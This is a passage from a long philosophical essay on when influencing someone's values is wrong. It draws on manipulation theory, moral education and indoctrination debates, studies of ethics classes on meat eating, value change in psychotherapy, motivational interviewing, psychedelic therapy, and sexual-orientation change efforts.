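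A right to mental integrity would cover her. It would protect people's minds from interference, much as the right to bodily integrity protects their bodies. Thomas Douglas's book *Protecting Minds* (2026) is about a right of this kind. What the dean did to Beth seems wrong even to people who have no view about manipulation, which gives some independent reason to believe in such a right.

A right to mental integrity is harder to apply to everyday influence. In an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026), Sean Aas points out that the human mind is not a closed system, because information constantly goes in and out as people reason with and influence one another. So the right can't forbid every change that someone makes to another person's mind without asking, only certain kinds of interference. Brainwashing is easy to classify as interference, but in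 the case of the Sunday dinners we would have to decide whether playing on a man's loneliness counts, which is much the same question as whether it is manipulation.

Greenspan's suggestion fits the dinners better. She thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. If the neighbour tells the widower at the start that she has been asked to convert him, the terms change and he can decide whether to come. Greenspan's suggestion doesn't require a general right over one's mind, but it helps less with strangers, who may have no agreed terms.

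Klenk also brings in rights. On his view, a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. He imagines a case where Desdemona really was unfaithful, so Othello's belief is true, but Othello could still complain about how Iago got him to hold it. However, this account, like Gibert's, needs a list of the injustices that people can do to one another's values, and nobody has a complete one.

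### Naming the trouble

In 2022 Anne Barnhill suggested a practical approach that doesn't require a complete theory of manipulation. For many purposes, she said, we should identify the specific feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The widower and his neighbour would make more progress by asking whether she should have told him about the list than by arguing about the word "manipulation".

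This is good advice, though a single feature may not be the whole problem. Inviting a lonely man to dinner is kind, and hiding the hope of converting a guest who has plenty of friends is fairly harmless. Inviting the lonely man while hiding that hope is worse than either, because he has more to lose by asking awkward questions.

Law needs some general wording, since people have to know in advance what it forbids. Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He doubts that one definition could cover all manipulation, and he offers two quite different accounts, the first of which is meant to capture only a set of important cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

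This works best when people lose something that others can measure. One of Sunstein's examples is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in compulsory fees. A court can compare the advertisement with the bill, but it has nothing similar to compare when someone comes home from a retreat with new values.

An approximate definition also leaves room for officials' own prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had called some sales practices manipulative. She thought they were too quick to assume that people who chose differently from them must have been manipulated, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. The risk is probably greater with values, because officials who find a religion absurd may conclude that nobody could have joined it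 freely. A law that forbids recruiters to hide the purpose of a meeting is safer in this respect than one that forbids them to manipulate people into extreme beliefs, because a court can apply the first law without deciding which beliefs are extreme.

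## Moral education and indoctrination

A two-year-old can't leave her family, whereas an adult who dislikes a recruiter's methods can usually leave the meeting. Her parents take a toy truck from her, give it to the boy who is crying for it, and say "good girl" if she doesn't scream. They do this many times before she can understand any reason for it. By the time she starts school, she may have learned to care about fairness, mostly through habit, praise and watching other people.

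Her parents seem to fail several of the five criteria. They gave her a value without engaging her reasoning, relied on how badly she wants their approval, and never had her consent. Yet hardly anyone thinks they manipulated her, and most people would think worse of them if they had let her keep the truck every time.

### The courtyard of habit

In his essay *Reason and Habit* (1974), the British philosopher R. S. Peters discussed what he called the paradox of moral education. He thought that a mature person should be moral because she sees the reasons for it. Small children can't see those reasons, so their parents have to begin with training. Peters asked how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition" (quoted in Harðarson, 2021, *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*).

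As Harðarson says, this isn't a logical paradox. People can learn to do something first and learn the reasons later, as they do with grammar. The difficulty is explaining how they move from one to the other, because a girl who has learned to share without thinking might never start thinking about it. Harðarson finds the same gap in Aristotle, who held that people acquire the ability to follow reason partly through habit but did not explain in detail how habit leads to autonomy.

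Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding of Aristotle. Forming a habit need not be mindless and may be part of how people come to see a situation correctly. This is plausible for sharing, since a girl who regularly hands a toy truck to a boy has many chances to notice his face when he gets it.

Some experiments suggest that the way children are encouraged to share affects how much they share later. In 2013 Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir found that three- and four-year-olds who had chosen to give something up for a sad puppet later shared more with another puppet than children who had been given no choice. In 2016 Julia Ulber and colleagues found that three-year-olds who had received material rewards for sharing later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. Both experiments measured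 sharing within a short session, so they can't show whether the effects last into adulthood.

### What makes teaching indoctrination

People who think such training has gone wrong often call it indoctrination, and the charge is common in politics. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022) mentions a task force that Idaho's lieutenant governor formed in 2021 to look for indoctrination in the state's schools. According to *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, most philosophers who enter these debates try to find criteria that separate well-founded accusations from partisan ones.

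A boarding school run by convinced vegetarians might teach its pupils from the age of seven that eating meat is wrong, and treat this as no less certain than arithmetic. The pupils would end up with the same value as Anna, who gave up meat as an adult, so any fault must lie in how the school teaches it or how the pupils hold it.

Some philosophers would object to the content of the lessons. They say teaching is indoctrination when it gets pupils to believe an ideology, a worldview made up of connected values and rigid beliefs. Ranalli points out that lessons on why democracy is just would then be indoctrination too. We could limit the charge to false or unjustified ideologies, but reasonable people disagree about which ones those are, and would disagree about whether vegetarianism is one of them.

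On other accounts, which focus on method, the school indoctrinates its pupils if it gets them to believe something without enabling them to assess it, perhaps by punishing anyone who asks questions. These accounts apply the bypassing criterion to a classroom and have similar problems. A clever school would teach its pupils the case against eating meat, along with replies to everything a meat-eater is likely to say. The pupils could win a debate on the subject, but most of us would still say that the school had indoctrinated them. Ranalli adds that good teachers sometimes have to bypass their pupils' reasoning, because children can't assess arguments until they have accepted some principles of reasoning on trust.

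John White proposed in 1967 that indoctrination depends on the teacher's intention. An indoctrinator tries to implant a belief so firmly that nothing will shake it. In White's 2016 version, the indoctrinator tries to prevent reflection on the belief. This definition covers a headmaster who keeps books that defend eating meat out of the school library, but not a young teacher who attended the school herself, has never heard a good argument for eating meat, and would happily discuss one. Yet her pupils may turn out exactly like his. Michael Hand (2018) objects to White in *Moral education and indoctrination* that if it is bad to prevent people from thinking for themselves, it is bad whether or not anybody meant to.

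Hand therefore defines indoctrination by its result, a belief that pupils hold on some basis other than evidence and argument. Because such a belief never rested on evidence, counter-evidence does little to correct it.

Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena also identify indoctrination by its result, but they think that result is a closed mind. Siegel (2009) reports in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* that they call people closed-minded about a belief if they can't or won't give due regard to reasons against it because they are too emotionally attached to its truth. The belief has become part of how they see themselves, so an objection feels like a threat. On this view, indoctrination comes in degrees, and people can recover from it. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Callan and Arena say that someone who instils closed-minded belief exploits the teacher's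 power over the learner and violates the learner's intellectual autonomy.

Siegel thinks closed-mindedness is only a symptom of a deeper fault, the habit of believing things without proper regard for evidence. Callan and Arena reply that gullible or lazy pupils have this habit too, and that making pupils gullible isn't the same as indoctrinating them. They seem to be right about what "indoctrination" means. A gullible school-leaver might give up vegetarianism the first time she is offered meat, which is hardly what people fear from indoctrination.

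Closed-mindedness about values is harder to identify, because emotional attachment is part of having a value. Someone who feels nothing when he lies hardly values honesty. We therefore have to decide when an attachment is excessive. A closed mind also isn't always a fault. Ranalli doubts that people who refuse to take climate change denial seriously are doing anything wrong. Similarly, if a man won't listen to a case for bringing back slavery, few of us would blame his teachers.

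In *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, Ranalli traces closed-mindedness to "epistemically insulating content", which includes a warning against taking the alternatives seriously. Suppose the vegetarian school teaches that only a cruel person would even wonder whether eating meat is all right. A pupil who begins to wonder will feel ashamed and stop, even with no teacher in the room. This explains well why indoctrination can last. But the man who won't discuss slavery may have learned a similar warning, and Ranalli's definition doesn't require indoctrination to be unethical. So even if we agree that a school has indoctrinated its pupils, we may still have to argue about whether it wronged them.

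### What schools may teach as true

In *A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand argues that reasonable people's disagreement about morality does not extend to its most basic standards. He is responding to the worry that this disagreement makes it impossible to teach children right from wrong without indoctrinating them, if indoctrination means instilling beliefs by something other than good reasons.

In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand sorts moral standards by the strength of the arguments for them. There are decisive reasons to keep promises and not to cheat, so teachers should try to persuade pupils to accept those standards. There are decisive reasons to reject others, such as bans on masturbation and homosexual acts, and teachers should show pupils what is wrong with the arguments for them. Where the arguments are inconclusive, teachers should explain both sides and let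 pupils decide. Hand puts "do not eat meat" in this group, so by his standards the vegetarian school should stop teaching its doctrine as certain, even if it is true.

His argument for the basic standards starts from facts about human life. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so each has a reasonable chance of winning a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there isn't enough of everything to go round. This creates a constant danger of conflict and broken agreements, and sympathy and self-interest don't reliably prevent them. Everyone therefore has a reason to want people, including themselves, to be committed to rules against killing, stealing and lying, and to fairness and helping those in need.

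White imagines a pupil who accepts Hand's argument but points out that society won't collapse if she steals some sweets. Hand replies that her trained dislike of stealing should stop her in the shop, and that the argument is for calmer moments when she asks whether this dislike is worth keeping. He adds that cooperation would collapse if everyone reasoned as she does. It is also hard to fake honesty in front of one's family for a lifetime, and most people care at least a little about those they would harm. These are good reasons for most people, but Hand's argument began from the fact that people's sympathy for strangers is limited, and those with the least sympathy most need persuading.

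*Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that the justification Hand gives in his book *A Theory of Moral Education* fails on its own terms, and that a teacher who relies on it may indoctrinate pupils unintentionally. This might happen even on Hand's own definition of indoctrination, because if the argument is weaker than the teacher thinks, something other than its strength must have persuaded her pupils. Clayton and Stevens argue that Hand's contractarian morality, which justifies moral rules by what people gain from sharing them, is in tension with his ban on indoctrination. There does seem to be a tension, since citizens who could not question the rules might keep the peace better than citizens who could.

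Hand distinguishes moral formation, which trains feelings, intentions and habits, from moral inquiry, which examines the reasons for moral standards. He thinks formation is defensible only if inquiry goes with it. This partly answers Peters. On this view, parents may train a child to share before she understands why, because there is a good reason to share, which she will later be able to examine.

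However, Matt Ferkany notes that Hand applies the word "indoctrination" only to beliefs, and apparently not to the shaping of desires. This is a serious gap where values are concerned. The vegetarian school could present both sides fairly in class, but show slides of diseased carcasses at lunch until the smell of bacon made its pupils sick. The pupils might be able to defend every belief they held, but they would still have grounds for complaint.

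Hand also thinks a class can discuss a settled question as long as it feels open to the pupils, and he borrows the phrase "the illusion of unsettlement" for this. This need not be deceptive. A maths teacher doesn't deceive her pupils by asking them to find a proof she already knows, but she would if she let them believe she had no answer in mind while steering them towards one. Sowey and Lockrobin, in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, agree with Hand that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but think the risk remains.

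### Young birds

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and critic, thought it was more important whether teachers themselves held the values they taught. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he contrasted grown birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet to die for his country believed it himself. A modern propagandist might consider the feeling worthless and still want young men to have it, because their deaths are useful to everyone else. Lewis called the older kind of education initiation and the newer kind conditioning.

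This explains what is sinister about the controllers in *Brave New World*, who don't live by the values they instil. But the vegetarian headmaster shares his pupils' diet and every value he teaches them, so Lewis's contrast doesn't show what is wrong with his school. A good teacher also doesn't have to share the value being taught. A mother who has never loved music may pay for piano lessons in the hope that her daughter will come to love it. She differs from the poultry-keeper because she wants this for her daughter's sake.

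In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that when we make decisions for someone who can't yet reason for herself, we must be able to argue that she will later agree we did the best thing for her. He was discussing paternalism in general, but this test suits moral education well. For example, parents who taught their daughter to share can expect her to agree with that decision as an adult.

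Rawls also explained why later agreement isn't enough. He imagined two people of different faiths and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's faith against their wishes. He thought using it would be wrong even though both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards. In his view, adults may decide for someone only when that person's reason is undeveloped or has failed, and they must be guided by principles of justice and by either what the person is known to want or what anyone would need whatever their aims. These limits prevent people from justifying their influence by producing approval for it.

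He also demanded that moral teaching be as reasoned as the child's understanding allows. Parents therefore owe their daughter fuller reasons as she grows. "Because I say so" may be the best answer they can give when she is two, but it is a poor one when she is twelve.

### What a class on meat changes

Few people have tested whether reasoned moral teaching changes what anyone does. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer reported what they believed was the first controlled study of ordinary university ethics teaching that measured behaviour outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel, who had earlier found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, predicted that the teaching would have no detectable effect on what students ate. Cokelet and Singer expected it to have one.

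The study involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of them read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could watch an optional film about factory farming. The others did the same with material on giving to charity. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

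The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, which left out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The reduction seemed to last at least several weeks. The receipts suggested only one clear convert to vegetarianism, so the reduction came from many students eating somewhat less meat. A separate test, in which students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, showed no difference between the groups. About 10% of those who used the vouchers in each group bought a meal without meat, though only a third of the students used them.

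All the teaching assistants in the meat group were vegetarians, so their example might have done more than Rachels's arguments. In a follow-up study of 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) used mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film in only half of the discussion groups. Among students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. The share of food purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, but stayed the same among 226 students who hadn't taken the courses. Students of non-vegetarian assistants cut down about as much as students of vegetarian ones.

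The film may have affected purchases more than opinions. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students whose group saw it, and from 30% to 25% among the rest. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The pandemic prevented them from following the students longer. They cite a similar study of 215 economics students by Andrew Jalil and colleagues. In that study, a class on the climate and health effects of meat reduced students' meat purchases at first, but the effect had more or less disappeared by the end of the year. But in 2023, Jalil and colleagues reported a reduction lasting three years.

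It is less clear whether the classes changed anyone's values. In the first study, students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought afterwards (a correlation of −0.13, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect one). Some may have changed their minds but kept eating burgers, and others may have stopped eating meat without changing their minds. Teaching can also have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one. Students who had read that luxuries are wrong while people starve were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had read about meat.

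School programmes are meant to influence character over a longer period. In 2023 Mitch Brown and colleagues pooled over 200 studies of character education and found a small average benefit. But a large American trial, published in 2010, tested seven such programmes in 84 primary schools and found no average improvement in children's social and character development. The comparison schools were already doing similar things, which may partly explain the result. The ordinary school curriculum therefore probably influences character less than its defenders and critics suppose, though a boarding school that controls its pupils' meals, friends and reading could have more influence.

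### A toddler, a school and a seminar

The table shows which of the five features are present in the toddler's training, at the vegetarian school, and in the Riverside classes, which stand in for a university ethics seminar.

| Feature | Toddler | Vegetarian school | University seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing rational agency | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| Exploiting biases or weaknesses | Mildly | Yes | Perhaps, in one exercise |
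| Deception | No | Yes | Not about meat |
| Lack of consent | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Outcome the person would not endorse | No | Probably not | Unknown |

The toddler's parents bypass her reasoning because she can't yet use it on this question, but they leave her free to use it later. The school engages its pupils' reasoning to defend the doctrine and obstructs it when they begin to doubt. This is worse than what the parents do, although on a strict reading the parents bypass reason more completely. The seminar asks students to find fault with Rachels's argument. But because the link between students' opinions and their purchases was weak, disgust or the example of others may have influenced some of them without engaging their judgement.

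The parents also use their daughter's need for approval, and would be exploiting it if they threatened to stop loving her. The school can use stronger pressure, since a pupil who doubts the doctrine may lose all her friends. The most questionable part of the seminar came at the end of the second study's discussions, when assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. One student stood up and announced that they would do it, which seemed to encourage others, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that such a pledge puts social pressure on students. The pressure was mild, and the assistant left the room while students decided, but it gave nobody a reason to think that eating meat is wrong.

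Parents can teach a child to share without deceiving her, though some tell her that Father Christmas is watching. The school gives its pupils the impression that no reasonable person defends eating meat, which misleads them even if eating meat is wrong. The seminar had no assigned reading in defence of meat, but the assistants presented both sides. In the first study, the researchers examined students' food purchases without telling them. Students might object to that as an invasion of privacy, but it isn't what changed their minds about meat.

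Nobody can get a toddler's consent, and the pupils' parents chose the school for them. The absence of consent therefore does little by itself to distinguish the innocent case from the troubling one. Consent matters more as children get older. A sixteen-year-old who asks to hear the other side, or to eat elsewhere, has a claim that a seven-year-old may not yet be able to make. The Riverside students chose a philosophy course but not the week's topic. They could leave during the film, and one did.

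Endorsement gives the most misleading result. The toddler will almost certainly be glad that she learned to share, and the pupils will probably be just as glad that they went to their school. Rawls's conversion example explains why we should trust her approval more than theirs. People who were brought up differently can see why children should learn to share, whereas the pupils' approval may depend on never having taken the other side seriously. The researchers didn't ask the Riverside students whether they were glad they took the class, but the students went back to dining halls that still served meat, among friends who hadn't read Rachels, and could change their minds again.

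## Psychotherapy

Psychotherapy clients, unlike the vegetarian school's pupils, ask to be changed, though they often can't say how they want to change. Suppose Helen sees a therapist because she can't sleep before phone calls to her father. A year later she sleeps well, calls him once a month instead of every day, and no longer minds much what he thinks of her. She is delighted, but her brother, who now visits their father alone, thinks the therapist has talked her out of caring about her family.

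Helen asked for help, which weakens any complaint she might have, but she asked only for help sleeping. She couldn't have told the therapist in advance which of her concerns she was willing to lose, because she didn't yet know that concern for her father's approval was keeping her awake. She was also unhappy, doubted her own judgement, and had to trust the therapist to make progress. Amit, Oppenheim-Weller and Karmel report in *The role of perceived self-transcendence values in forming functional relationships with professionals* that clients have stronger relationships with therapists whom they see as putting concern for others first. That is a sensible reason to trust a therapist, but that trust probably also makes clients more open to the therapist's other values.

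Some effective methods involve little argument. A man who is terrified of spiders usually knows that the ones in his house are harmless. In exposure therapy, his therapist has him look at a spider, then stand near it, and eventually hold it, until the fear fades. This barely engages his reasoning, but it brings his fear into line with what he already believes. It is much less clear what Helen's feelings about her father should match.

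### Do clients take on their therapists' values?

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients. He tested their moral values about sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy, and tested their therapists' values too. The patients who improved moved towards their therapists' values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away from them.

Twelve patients is a very small sample, and therapists may not have caused the movement. Therapists tend to agree about which values are healthy, as Jay Jensen and Allen Bergin found when they surveyed 425 American professionals in 1988. A woman who recovers from depression may return to values that most people around her share, including her therapist. In 1967 Joan Welkowitz and colleagues found that patients' values were closer to their own therapist's than to other therapists', but they measured the values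 only once, so patients may have started with therapists whose values were already similar to theirs.

Another difficulty is that therapists often decide who has improved. If Helen's therapist thinks independence is part of mental health, he will count her indifference to her father's opinion as progress. Agreement with therapists would then correlate with rated improvement even if therapy had no other benefit.

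Timothy Kelly, in a 1990 review, and Larry Beutler and a colleague, in a 1991 review, took patients' movement towards their therapists' values seriously. In 1992 Kelly and Hans Strupp studied 36 pairs of patients and therapists with the Rokeach Value Survey, in which people rank values such as freedom, family security and salvation. Therapists seemed to see more improvement in patients who took on their values, but the patients themselves and independent clinicians did not clearly see it. We would expect this pattern if therapists sometimes mistake agreement for health.

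*Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, links good outcomes to patients and therapists having similar but not identical values. Werbart (2018) cites a more specific conclusion from Beutler and colleagues, that patients do best when they and their therapist share humanitarian and intellectual values but disagree about how much personal safety and closeness to others matter. Helen might therefore benefit from a therapist who cares less about family closeness than she does. That argument wouldn't satisfy her brother, who doubts that the change is a benefit.

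There is little newer evidence. Lingiardi, Muzi and colleagues (2018) searched three decades of research on therapies descended from psychoanalysis for *Do therapists' subjective variables impact on psychodynamic psychotherapy outcomes?* Only three of the 30 studies they found dealt with therapists' values and attitudes, and the effects on outcome were weak. Two of those three concerned therapists' views about what cures patients, which tells us little about moral or religious values. They add that research on values in therapy has become less popular since the 1980s. *Patient-Therapist Expectancy Convergence and Outcome in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* examines whether patients and therapists grow more alike in how well they expect the treatment to work, rather than in their values. Clients probably move towards their therapists' values to some extent, but nobody has a good estimate of how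 far, and it is unclear whether this happens in the therapies most people now receive.

### Value conversion

Even a small shift in clients' values raises an ethical question, because therapists have many clients and few of them seek therapy to change their morals. In 1986 the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit called this "value conversion" and asked when it is appropriate. He distinguished values that bear on mental health from moral, religious and political ones. A therapist who helps a client stop despising herself is doing his job, but if he uses the sessions to convert her to socialism, he reduces her freedom, works outside his competence, and breaks the agreement under which she came.

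The distinction is useful but doesn't settle Helen's case. She may need to care less about her father's approval in order to sleep, but caring less is also a moral position about what adult children owe their parents. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, a study of whether chatbots suit mental health work, mentions research showing that therapists' and clients' values affect the goals of treatment and even what counts as change. If so, a therapist can't set his values aside and then decide what would help. Tjeltveit's recommendations included that therapists know their own values, present alternatives fairly, and consider referring a client elsewhere when the two differ greatly over morals, religion or politics.

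Professional codes are closer to Tjeltveit on the first two points than on the last. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code requires counsellors to be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them. It also forbids referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counsellor's personal values. Referral protects a client from a counsellor who might try to convert him, but it can feel like a rejection, especially to a gay client whose counsellor disapproves of his relationships. The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's code has no separate rule against imposing values, but it requires psychologists to respect clients' self-determination and to explain the nature and expected course of therapy as early as feasible.

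A therapist can obey a ban on imposing values and still influence a client's values. Helen's therapist, for example, might lean forward whenever she mentions something she wants for herself. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed recordings of a successful case treated by Carl Rogers, the founder of "non-directive" therapy. Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of remark than to others, and the client came to make more of several of the kinds he favoured. This was one client, who might have changed in that way anyway. Still, if even Rogers steered clients without meaning to, other therapists probably do too.

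Therapists could at least try to notice it. *Sociopolitical Values as the Deep Culture in Culturally-Competent Psychotherapy* argues that training in how to treat clients from other cultures has almost entirely neglected political values, which often matter a great deal to people's relationships and choices. A therapist who would never criticise a client's religion might still treat her wish to stay at home with her children as a symptom. Tjeltveit (1999), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, argues that therapists can't discuss ethical practice without drawing on traditional ethical theories. That seems right in Helen's case, since nobody can say whether her therapist overstepped without some view of what she owed her father.

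### Reasons in the client's own words

Motivational interviewing steers clients on purpose. The psychologist William Miller introduced it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Miller first used it with problem drinkers, who tend to defend their drinking when someone tells them to stop. The counsellor therefore gets the drinker to make the case for stopping.

The method depends heavily on which questions the counsellor asks. She might ask a drinker how important it is to him to cut down, on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says 6, she asks why he didn't say 3. Any honest answer is a reason to drink less, perhaps that he missed his daughter's school play. If she asked why he didn't say 9, he would start listing reasons to go on drinking. She repeats his reasons for change back to him, asks for more detail, and spends less time on the rest of what he says. She also draws out the conflict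 between his drinking and other things he values, such as being a good father.

The questions affect what clients say. In 2010 Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers had counsellors alternate, within a single session, between this approach and a more neutral discussion of what led to and followed from the client's drinking. Clients gave more reasons to change when counsellors used this approach. It is less certain how much this helps them later. A 2023 Cochrane review pooled 93 trials on alcohol and other drugs and found benefits that were modest at best and mostly shrank with time.

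In developing motivational interviewing, Miller drew on Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from what they do and say. If the method works this way, a skilled interviewer could talk people into caring about almost anything by getting them to say it aloud, which is a little worrying. But a problem drinker in counselling also gives reasons that he believes and that the counsellor didn't supply, and he can compare them with his own experience. Although the counsellor draws out mainly one side of the argument, the drinker already knows the other side very well.

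The same technique would be more objectionable if a recruiter used it to ask a lonely student why she didn't rate her interest in the sect even lower. Miller and Rollnick recognize this danger and advise against the method when the interviewer has a personal stake in the result. They also recommend neutrality when no option is clearly better, as in deciding whether to have a child. This is a good rule, but someone has to decide which options are clearly better. Most of us would trust a counsellor to decide this about heavy drinking, but not about whether Helen should call her father.

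### A drug that may change beliefs

In psychedelic-assisted treatment, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, while one or two therapists keep watch. The therapists also prepare the patient and discuss the experience with them afterwards. Many patients describe the experience as one of the most meaningful of their lives, and some come away with a new view of the world.

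In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported that people who had planned to attend psychedelic ceremonies tended to be less inclined afterwards to believe that reality is purely physical, and the shift was still detectable six months later. The researchers saw a similar shift in depressed patients who took psilocybin in a trial. In a larger survey that Sandeep Nayak and colleagues published in 2023, the share of respondents who called themselves believers in God or some other ultimate reality rose from 29% before the experience to 59% after it. But the survey included only people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs, and it relied on their memories of what they used to believe. When Nayak and colleagues questioned people before and after they took a psychedelic, they found that people became more inclined to attribute minds to other things, but they did not find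 that atheists became believers.

There is less evidence about values. In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported that seven patients with depression felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian political views after psilocybin, unlike seven people who hadn't taken it. The groups were too small to show much. Recovery from depression, whatever its cause, might also have changed how the patients felt about nature.

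Even if such changes are uncommon, someone considering the treatment should know about them. William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that ordinary consent procedures aren't enough for psilocybin, and that doctors should tell patients about possible changes in personality and values. This information helps, but patients still can't know what the experience will be like, which is the problem Paul raises about parenthood. Daniel Villiger replied in 2024 that patients often know enough. They know they want to escape their present state and that the treatment may help, so they can choose in line with their values even if they can't imagine the experience.

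Villiger gives the convincing example of a woman who has been severely depressed for ten years and would accept a small risk of becoming religious in order to get better. But accepting the risk that the drug will change her doesn't give her therapists permission to decide how. In a small experiment from 2015, ten healthy volunteers were more responsive to suggestions under LSD than after a placebo. If patients are similarly suggestible, a therapist's passing remark that everything is connected may affect them more than it would in ordinary conversation. Matthew Johnson, a psychedelic researcher, warned colleagues in 2021 against bringing their own spiritual beliefs into the treatment, for example by putting a statue of the Buddha in the room. This seems a sensible precaution, since the statue isn't meant to treat depression.

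### When the client's request isn't enough

Some gay and bisexual people have asked therapists to make them heterosexual. Although sexual orientation isn't a value in the sense used here, practices meant to change it often teach clients that their attractions are a defect. Even when these practices don't change clients' attractions, they may change what clients think a good life is and whether they think they can have one.

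In 1974 Gerald Davison, then president of a leading association of behaviour therapists, argued that therapists should stop offering treatment to change homosexual clients' sexual orientation, even to clients who requested it. He thought clients requested it because of prejudice, and that therapists who agreed strengthened the prejudice. Ellen Sturgis and Henry Adams objected in 1978 that refusing treatment put the therapist's values in place of the client's.

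The evidence has since made much of this dispute unnecessary. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies and concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The association has opposed such attempts since, and British professional bodies have signed a joint statement calling them unethical. The extent of the harm is harder to measure. In 2020 John Blosnich and colleagues reported that people who had undergone such attempts were considerably more likely to have thought about or attempted suicide. Paul Sullins replied that much of this suicidal thinking and behavior had occurred before the treatment, and Blosnich and colleagues disputed his analysis. But therapists don't need proof of great harm to refuse a treatment that is unlikely to work, even when a client sincerely asks for it.

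Davison's argument would still matter if an effective treatment existed, but it seems too strong as a general rule, because many requests reflect what other people think. Helen may want independence partly because her friends admire it. Prejudice is a good reason for a therapist to ask where a wish comes from, but it doesn't show that the wish isn't the client's own. The task force recommended helping clients explore their situation without deciding the outcome for them. This allows a therapist to support a religious man who chooses celibacy, as long as the therapist doesn't promise that the man's attractions will go away.

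### Applying the five criteria

The test of whether an influence bypasses rational agency distinguishes these practices less well than one might expect. Motivational interviewing mostly passes, because the drinker thinks about real reasons, though the counsellor chooses which ones he dwells on. A psychedelic session partly fails, since the drug can produce a conviction without any argument for it. Therapists can reduce this problem by treating what the patient felt as something to examine over the following weeks, as they would a dream. Some early attempts to change sexual orientation used electric shocks, which clearly bypassed reasoning. Later attempts consist largely of talk, but that does not make them more acceptable.

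We learn more from the weaknesses involved. The counsellor uses the drinker's tendency to be moved by his own words, but in support of a concern he already has, much as Save More Tomorrow uses people's dislike of losses. A patient's suggestibility under a psychedelic is a serious weakness, and therapists who promote a worldview exploit it. Practitioners who offer to change a man's orientation often rely on his shame and his fear of losing his family or church. Letting the client set the goals of treatment gives the therapist less chance to use a weakness for his own ends. But this offers little protection when the weakness produced the goals, as shame may have produced the man's request to change his orientation.

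Disclosure is the obvious safeguard against deception. A counsellor can tell the drinker that she will ask mainly about his reasons to cut down. The method would probably still work, since default options usually remain effective when people know about them. If she would rather he didn't find out, her influence is hidden and she should reconsider it. A psychedelic therapist should mention possible changes in belief as well as nausea. Anyone who tells a client that therapy can change his sexual orientation misinforms him about the most important fact, and the client can complain that he was misled even if the person who told him sincerely believed it.

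The false promise also invalidates that client's consent. The drinker's consent is straightforward if he chose to come, but weaker if a court sent him and he will go to prison if he quits therapy. Helen agreed to work on her sleep. Once her therapist saw that her father's approval was the issue, he should have asked whether she wanted to care less about it, or to go on caring and sleep anyway. Asking again as the goals change lets her correct the course of the therapy, as Ammann's test requires. Being free to leave also lets her do this, unless the therapist treats every wish to leave as a symptom. When the therapy uses a psychedelic, more of the consent has to be settled during preparation.

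Clients' later approval is the least reliable test. The drinker's approval is worth something, because he wanted to be a better father before he met the counsellor and still does. A psychedelic may produce both a new belief and an unusual certainty that it is true, so a patient's enthusiasm the next morning shows little. In 2003 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer published interviews with 200 people who said they had become more heterosexual, most of them after some form of therapy or religious counselling. Many readers took this as proof that the practices could work. In 2012 Spitzer apologised, because he could not have known whether their accounts were true. Disclosure and freedom to leave don't remove this difficulty. It would help if someone other than the therapist asked clients about the change a year or two later, though Helen's answer would probably still differ from her brother's.

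## Advertising

Helen chose her therapist, and his job was to help her. Advertisers approach people who haven't asked for anything, and they work for whoever is selling the product. But they seldom hide this, and most adults who see a perfume on a billboard know that somebody wants them to buy it.

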